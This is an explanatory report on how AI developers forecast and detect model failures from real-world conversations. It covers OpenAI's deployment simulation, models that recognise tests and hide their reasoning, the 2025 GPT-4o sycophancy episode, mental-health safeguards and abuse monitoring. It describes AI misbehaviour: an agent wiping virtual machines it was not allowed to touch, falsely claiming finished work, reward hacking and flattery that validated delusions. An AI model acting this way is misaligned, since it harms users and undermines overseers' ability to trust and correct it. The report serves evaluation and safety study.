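The figure of 2.5 is a rough measure of the accuracy a developer loses by relying on the previous model's users. The loss is small enough that OpenAI could learn about these faults with little need to wait for GPT-5.4's own users. But the two models were versions of the same product, released about three months apart, and the loss could be much larger between products that people use differently.

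Recent conversations are probably better than old ones for forecasting a new model's failures. Failure rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may arise because OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's standing instructions between releases.

OpenAI has also used the method for later models. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts but called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 answered its own users' messages, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misleading behaviour. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6. This result is more reassuring than it would have been in March, when the simulation had also shown almost none.

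However, OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because its improvements to the simulation had changed it so much in the meantime. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks for future models.

### Tests that models recognise

Another reason to use real conversations is that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that this awareness had already influenced some test results.

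Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The ordinary tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a demand for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

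The researchers also looked for model reasoning about oversight, such as how someone will grade the model's answer. This reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, a similar share of simulated ones, and up to 76% of cases in one group of tests.

The advantage may be shrinking as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original sessions, which came from several models, the figure was 0.76%. OpenAI gives more weight to another test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol saw a real and a simulated version of the same session and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra may notice things that this older model misses.

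The graders for misleading behaviour also need to read a model's reasoning, because they often can't tell deception from error by the final answer alone. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models. Tomek Korbak, who helped develop deployment simulation, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend, according to the news site Transformer. If it continues, graders could miss misbehaviour in a simulation, however realistic, and searches of real traffic after release could miss it too.

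### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent's session is harder to replay than a chatbot's answer, which is easy to generate again. The agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one session, and the files and servers will have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

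Williams and colleagues therefore had another model play the part of the tools. When the agent issued a command, this simulator wrote the response that the real system might have given. It worked from four kinds of information:

- the original session, including any errors that occurred in it
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could actually run commands
- a database of past commands and responses
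- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4 for coding. A judge, again a model, saw the real and simulated endings of a session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A person or a stronger model might still have seen a difference.

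OpenAI then used the method to compare new agents with old ones. It counted severe actions, which it defines as those a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of staff use later showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it wiped three others without asking.

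The agreement between forecast and monitoring is encouraging, but the forecast was based partly on sessions from staff who were already using an unfinished version of GPT-5.6, not only on use of the older model. OpenAI had in effect begun a small internal release and was learning from it too.

In the Astra simulation, the monitor flagged 34 severe actions for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test made little difference to the comparison. Numbers this small can show that one model is better than another, but they come from OpenAI's own engineers, and the company warns against using them to measure risk to outside customers.

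### Public conversations in place of private ones

The method depends on logs that only OpenAI has. To see what others could do without those logs, the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. People had those conversations in 2023 and 2024, with models several generations older than GPT-5.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

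*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines the errors more closely, across five OpenAI models and 19 faults. The correlation between WildChat rates and real ones was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. That is good enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but often too imprecise to show whether a fault's rate has doubled. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, so an outsider with the model and a public dataset could have discovered the fault.

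WildChat worked much worse for faults connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The forecasting errors for six such faults were about 37 times as large as for the others. This isn't surprising, since people in 2023 rarely asked chatbots to work on long projects. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

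Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misleading behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. For most other faults, an outside grader can apparently produce at least a rough figure without the reasoning.

### What old conversations can't show

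OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure faults that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. At ChatGPT's scale in mid-2025, a fault that occurred once in 10 million messages would have happened about 250 times a day.

A developer can learn more from a sample of the same size by including more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the imbalance. For individual prompts, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then calculating how likely the original model was to give them. This method needs about 500 answers to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would need 10,000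 to produce one harmful answer on average.

These techniques still need realistic prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models produce answers that use extreme amounts of computing, and its estimates vary substantially with the choice of prompts. Jones and colleagues' extrapolations have the same weakness.

A new feature may bring new kinds of requests. If a company gives its chatbot access to people's bank accounts for the first time, no old conversation will contain a request to pay a bill. Testers can write such requests, but they must guess what customers will ask for and how often. Users may also bring harder problems to a more capable model. OpenAI acknowledges that its results for closely related models do not show that the method would still work after a large change in capability.

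Old logs also lack the jailbreaks that attackers will write for the new model, so a low rate of harmful answers in a simulation is weak evidence that the model will resist deliberate attacks. OpenAI still uses red-teaming to test that resistance.

The forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, as well as business accounts, temporary chats, software that uses the API, and any conversation with an attached file. Some exclusions protect privacy, and others were technical. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, and apps built on the API can use the model in ways that are rare on ChatGPT. The measurements after release had the same gaps, so they can't be used to check whether the forecasts were wrong for the excluded traffic.

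The grader also judges only one answer in each conversation. The old model wrote its side of the earlier messages, so the simulation can't show whether the new model would have taken the conversation in a different direction over the previous twenty messages. This limitation may or may not have contributed to the low forecast for encouraging emotional reliance, which was a third of the measured rate. Williams and colleagues don't explain that error, and simulating more turns had not helped them in general.

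### First releases, small developers and outside auditors

A company that already has a popular chatbot can use this method for every new version, and has little excuse for missing a common fault that its users' old messages would have revealed. It cannot use the method for its first release, because it has no earlier messages to replay. OpenAI was in this position when it opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020.

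A new company today is in a better position because it can start with WildChat's public conversations. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The company can't convert those rates into daily numbers of harmful answers or needless refusals without knowing what people will ask. A sample of public conversations would give a rough estimate for ordinary chat, but it would be much less useful for Beam's main purposes, which include coding and agent work.

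Beam's weights are open, so people can run the model on their own computers, where Reflection can't see what they ask. A developer that releases open weights may never get most records of how its model is used, so waiting for them is a poor plan. It also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, which makes a forecast before release more useful to it than to OpenAI.

Cost is another obstacle for small developers. Generating 100,000 answers and having a strong model grade each one for many faults takes a lot of computing. A smaller sample is cheaper but will miss more of the rare faults. However, a company with few users will also encounter fewer of them.

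Auditors who want to test coding agents have to look for other records. The British AI Security Institute took tasks from its own staff's Claude Code sessions and ran them in its test environment to see whether models noticed the difference (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). *EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains 145 real sessions with coding agents, most from a collection called DataClaw. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) instead describes running the tested model inside the software that real agents use.

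Collections this small can make a test more convincing, but they can't show how often a fault occurs. An agent that got through 145 sessions without a failure could still fail in 2% of all sessions, even if those 145 were a fair sample of real use.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. No company could do this with private logs, because none can see the others'. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, a tool Anthropic developed to test models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings closely matched. The agreement may mean that behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts behaviour in extreme ones, or that both rankings mostly reflect a model's general quality. The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll concede that it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

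An auditor who relies on public conversations also can't check how accurately they represent current use. OpenAI could measure the 2.44-fold error only because it had private traffic to compare with the forecasts, and WildChat's conversations were with OpenAI's older models. Nobody has published the same comparison for Claude or Gemini. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public datasets against their private logs and to help build newer datasets with longer conversations and more tool use. Until they do, an outsider can discover a new fault in a company's model but will have trouble estimating how many users will encounter it.

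## ChatGPT's flattery and its users in distress, 2025–2026: harms that build up over a conversation

OpenAI's deployment simulation grades one answer at a time, but some harms build up over many answers, none of which looks very bad on its own. Flattery can cause harm this way, and so can a chatbot's replies to someone losing touch with reality.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger,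 ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

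Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also gave a small number of users the new model in an A/B test and tracked their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to it. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

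None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Without a test for sycophancy, OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the trial users' approval. It released the model because the users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

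The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models before everyone else. OpenAI could have made most of these changes without records from the failed release. For example, it could have decided a month earlier that a tester's unease was enough reason to delay a launch.

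### Tests for flattery already existed

Tests for sycophancy already existed, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to invent one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the measurement of sycophancy to tests from 2022, in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and published their tests about 18 months before the GPT-4o update.

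In one test, researchers asked AI assistants to comment on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, then asked again after adding, for example, that the user had written the text or really disliked it. The assistants praised the same text more when the user liked it and less when the user didn't. In another test, the researchers responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant wrong guess from the user lowered one model's accuracy by up to 27%.

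These tests might have missed part of the problem with GPT-4o. They mostly concern facts and feedback on writing, whereas some of the worst replies in April 2025 endorsed a person's feelings or plans. Researchers have since developed tests for that too. ELEPHANT measures how much a model validates the image people want to have of themselves, and SYCON Bench measures how soon a model starts agreeing with a user under sustained pressure. But the 2023 feedback test comes close to measuring what users complained about, and running it on the old and new versions of GPT-4o would have taken few resources.

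A developer also has to decide how much agreement is too much, because ordinary models already flatter people. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares a model with no special instructions with versions told to put accuracy first or to be strongly sycophantic. The ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, the accuracy-first version 54.8% and the sycophantic version 89.5%. On a truthfulness test that put conversational pressure on the models, the accuracy-first version got 81.9% right, the ordinary one 59.6% and the sycophantic one 8.7%. The GPT-4o update was presumably less extreme than a model told to flatter, so the gap would have been smaller, but a comparison like this would probably still have given the uneasy testers a measurement to cite.

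### Why trial users can prefer the worse model

A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because users may prefer answers that match their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues had studied this using 15,000 pairs of answers from an older Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked the answer they preferred. They used a model to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

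A six-point bias is small in one comparison, but training repeats the comparison many times and rewards the model for exploiting it. Flattery still isn't inevitable, because people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly to score well on a model of human preferences, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

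The other A/B measures can share the same bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. So ratings, side-by-side choices and continued use may all favour the flattering model. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI needed a measure of something other than approval, and a test written in advance could have provided one.

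OpenAI says that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. It learned this from real use, and it would have been harder to learn from a test. Such reliance can make a mild fault serious, because an assistant that overpraises a poem may also overpraise a plan to stop taking medication.

### Protections that weaken as a conversation goes on

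OpenAI had been training its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy and direct people towards help. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that these protections work best in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules, because parts of its safety training can degrade as the conversation grows.

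Long conversations are riskier even if a model's safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to each message from a person in crisis. Over 500 messages, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If the chance per message rises during the conversation, a test of single answers will understate the danger even more.

OpenAI also said that some harmful content got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, so the company was adjusting the thresholds. It said the existing protections focused on acute self-harm and could miss other kinds of crisis. In OpenAI's example, someone who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and respond with curiosity, which could reinforce the belief.

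OpenAI probably did not need to learn from people in crisis that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. It knew how long a conversation its models could handle, and its testers could have written long conversations or had another model play the user. In October 2025, it reported a similar test, using a new set of difficult long conversations based on real situations and chosen because the models were likely to fail. Its latest models behaved reliably in more than 95% of cases.

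Real conversations probably did make these tests better. A tester who wants to see a failure may push towards it within twenty messages, while a distressed person may talk for weeks about work, sleep and family before the danger shows. *Position* (2026) describes conversations involving delusions in which people told a chatbot that they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and it kept affirming their interpretation without suggesting ordinary explanations. Relatives who later read the exchanges saw the chatbot's usual supportive language become part of the person's evidence that the delusion was true.

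Researchers outside the companies have obtained some of these records. One analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users found high rates of sycophantic messages, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Such logs can show how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often, because the researchers chose people who had been harmed.

### How many people were affected

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates, based on its own traffic, of how often three kinds of distress occur. The table also converts these estimates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, a figure ChatGPT had passed by then.

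| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including less explicit thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI's detectors wrongly flag some people. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any product with this many users will have many who are ill or suicidal. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow people over time.

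OpenAI didn't need these estimates to start, because it could have inferred from mental health surveys that a service with hundreds of millions of users must have many in crisis. The estimates were more useful for deciding how many human reviewers to hire and for setting thresholds that wouldn't overwhelm them with false alarms.

### What clinicians supplied

Clinicians from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers and checked OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI used this work to build detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it then used to train and grade the model.

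In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The improved model acknowledges the user's fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. Clinicians could have written such answers before OpenAI released its first chatbot.

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. It estimated how much less often the model broke the guidelines in real conversations, had clinicians compare the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult ones, and ran automated tests on the new GPT-5 and the August version.

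| Area | Fewer poor answers in real use | Fewer poor answers than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated test, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% good |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% good |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% good |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers. A new model will tend to look better on examples chosen because the old model failed them, even if it makes as many mistakes elsewhere. The clinicians' ratings are more independent and show a smaller improvement, although they use a different model as the baseline. The estimate from real use matters most, but it depends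 on OpenAI's own guidelines and its ability to find the relevant conversations.

In May 2026 OpenAI extended its protections to danger that develops gradually, including across separate chats. If someone mentions wanting to hurt themselves on Monday and asks an ordinary-sounding question about a dangerous substance on Wednesday, a system that sees only Wednesday's chat would miss the warning sign. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes when a conversation raises a serious concern. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time.

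Clinicians advised on when to write a summary and how long it should stay relevant. OpenAI tested the summaries on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Safe answers rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several chats, and a related improvement raised them by 50% in long single conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. OpenAI could have written these test conversations years earlier, although older models might have been worse at writing the summaries.

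### What companion chatbots had already shown

There is a good case that OpenAI should have expected people to become attached to ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. When Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users grieved as if they had lost someone. In October 2024, six months before the GPT-4o update, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots.

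The earlier cases were enough to justify writing tests for emotional reliance and asking clinicians what a good answer would be. OpenAI couldn't have learned from Replika what share of its own users would form such bonds, because people use companion apps for a relationship but mostly use ChatGPT for help with tasks. That uncertainty mainly affected how large the safeguard had to be.

People had already used ChatGPT this way. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She died in 2024, before the update that made the model more flattering. Her case also shows why a good answer from the model may not be enough, since the people who could have helped her didn't know she was suicidal.

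### Alerts, age checks and a version for teenagers

Many of OpenAI's later safeguards try to involve such people. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued it. His parents say that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide in the last months of his life, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025).

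Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025) explains that if an automated system detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and contacts the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI preferred raising some false alarms to staying silent. In July 2026 it also began alerting parents when it bans their teenager's account for violent activity.

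These controls protect only teenagers whose families set them up. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which other accounts belong to minors, as it prepared to allow adult content. The system bases its estimate on how old the account is, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that running the system helps the company learn which signals make the estimates more accurate.

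Age prediction depends on real use more than most of the other safeguards here. It takes usage data, not a child psychologist's judgment, to establish how strongly a burst of messages at four in the afternoon suggests that someone is 15. But OpenAI already had years of ChatGPT records, including accounts whose owners had given their age, so it could have built a first version without a new release. Feedback after launch is lopsided, because an adult mistaken for a teenager can complain and prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, while a teenager mistaken for an adult has little reason to report the error. To count the teenagers it misses, OpenAI would need another way of finding out users' ages.

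OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. By November, its age prediction system could also move an account into that version after the owner had used the adult one, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts to parents about eating disorders. It based the rules on research into adolescent development, most of which was available before ChatGPT. Child-safety experts told Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted. OpenAI has started to publish results from tests for under-18s, which outsiders can check.

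Adults have had a similar alert since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can nominate a friend or relative, who has to accept. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained staff review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and can send the contact a short message that leaves out what the user wrote. The feature is based on long-standing evidence that social connection protects people from suicide.

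Use also showed that people may not know the feature exists. When reporters for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) created a new account, ChatGPT never mentioned it. When they asked about it directly in voice mode, where the feature doesn't work, ChatGPT at first suggested that they were thinking of another app. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to reach out when they believe they are a burden to others. OpenAI reports "good adoption" but gave NPR no numbers. Only data from real use could show whether people who feel like a burden sign up.

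Disputes over responsibility continued in October 2026, when eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states present sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI has said that its goal isn't to hold people's attention. But its A/B test of GPT-4o measured patterns of use, among other things, and a company that selects models this way could increase dependence without intending to.

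### Searching for conversations that go badly

OpenAI has also developed a way to find faults that nobody has thought to test for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was worsening. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted their evidence and grouped similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

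In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro that would delete selected data under certain conditions. The request could have meant deleting either cells in a few columns or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and came back surprised and annoyed, saying that all their data was gone. The judge model detected the change in mood and attributed it to ChatGPT assuming the user meant entire rows, when it should have asked first or chosen the less destructive option.

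This works well because the user discovered and described the damage. A reader who saw only the request and the code might have thought the answer was fine. A careful tester could have predicted that ambiguous deletion requests are dangerous, but probably not every form they take. The same search also found a chatbot that ended eight messages in a row with the same needless question.

Better models made the method possible. On a test that combined real conversations with examples from red-teamers, GPT-5 found more of the real faults than OpenAI's o3 and raised fewer false alarms, and o3 did better than o1. OpenAI had the conversations years earlier, but the automated judges of late 2024 weren't good enough for it to learn much from them.

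A violation rate twice as high as usual is a useful clue about where to look, but most violations still occur in other conversations. If moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they account for only about 10% of conversations with violations. Even if moods worsened in 20% of conversations, the share would be a third.

The method is weakest when users are happy with a harmful answer. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card in what looked like a romance scam. The user had got what they wanted, and any harm would fall on the recipient. The judge caught it only because the message contained pleas that the search wrongly flagged as the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". Flattery is even harder to find this way, because a person told that their delusion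 is a great discovery may become more cheerful with every message.

Evidence from another company suggests that such users often approve. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations and wrote users' romantic messages in full in others. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than average.

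A developer can look for this kind of harm without relying on the user's reaction. SycoDrift, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, labels each of the user's claims by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is. The grader can then distinguish warranted agreement from agreement that leaves a dangerous mistake uncorrected. But the developer has to know what kinds of mistake to look for, so this test lacks some of the advantage of Sheahan's method.

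Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could see this only because those users came back and told Claude.

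## Monitoring for abuse across many accounts

Usage data can improve other safeguards, but monitoring for abuse across many accounts can't run without it. People who regret sending a message that Claude wrote for them sometimes come back and say so, but people who use a chatbot to cheat others have little reason to disclose it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an exception, a person who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Companies have to find most of these users by studying what many accounts do over time.

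### Abuse that no single request reveals

The scammer worked for a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. Its workers used ChatGPT to write adverts, analyse accounts and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Many honest businesses make the same requests. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but this estimate is based mainly on what the scammers typed, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

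A harmful project can also consist of steps that look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask both questions. A filter that evaluates one request at a time, like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, can't distinguish an administrator from an attacker.

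Distillation is harder still to recognise from one request. It means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which companies routinely do with their own models to make cheaper ones. Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst could write the same prompt. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could exceed, so many of these accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

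### From logs to a ban

Monitoring starts when a company decides which records to keep and which to examine. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations in bulk. The system could start from a random sample or from conversations that Claude had picked out as relevant to a subject, such as American politics before the 2024 election.

A model then wrote a short description of each conversation, for example of the task the user wanted done. Another program turned each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. Clio used k-means clustering to sort these lists into a fixed number of groups, putting similar descriptions together. Finally, a model read examples from each group and gave the group a title.

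Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can connect accounts that ask for the same thing in different words. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known subjects, it identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Examining 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

But Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share, so it could easily overlook one very dangerous person. Anthropic therefore also summarises what each account does. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain how a model first condenses every exchange into a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries from one user and writes a report that rates the possible harm and cites the exchanges that support the rating. In their example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be a developer testing a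 page or a fraudster generating fake clicks on adverts. A report covering several hundred clicks would probably show which.

Some account-level signals don't require anyone to read a conversation. Anthropic looks for sudden spikes in activity that are unusual compared with typical account behavior. In the DeepSeek case, it noticed accounts with identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods.

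A person then checks the automated systems' findings. When Anthropic launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, reviewers began with the report on the user. If they agreed that the report looked bad, they read the exchanges it cited and also a random sample, which would help them see whether the model had picked unrepresentative ones. Anthropic also learned from the reviewers' decisions how often the model's ratings were right, and it rewrote the model's instructions to improve the ratings.

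The company can warn or ban users, require proof of identity, or turn off only one tool on an account. It also uses what its investigators learn to adjust its other safeguards. Anthropic (2025) says it regularly updates its Usage Policy and classifiers to reflect how people use its models.

### What the existing filters had missed

Clio detected a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that someone was running the accounts together to produce spam. Clio also detected accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others whose owners were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts.

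Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's filters. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the filters had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

When the filters and the other method disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. The filters had often flagged people asking for help with job applications, perhaps because a CV contains so many personal details that the request resembles an attempt to track someone. They had also flagged harmless programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

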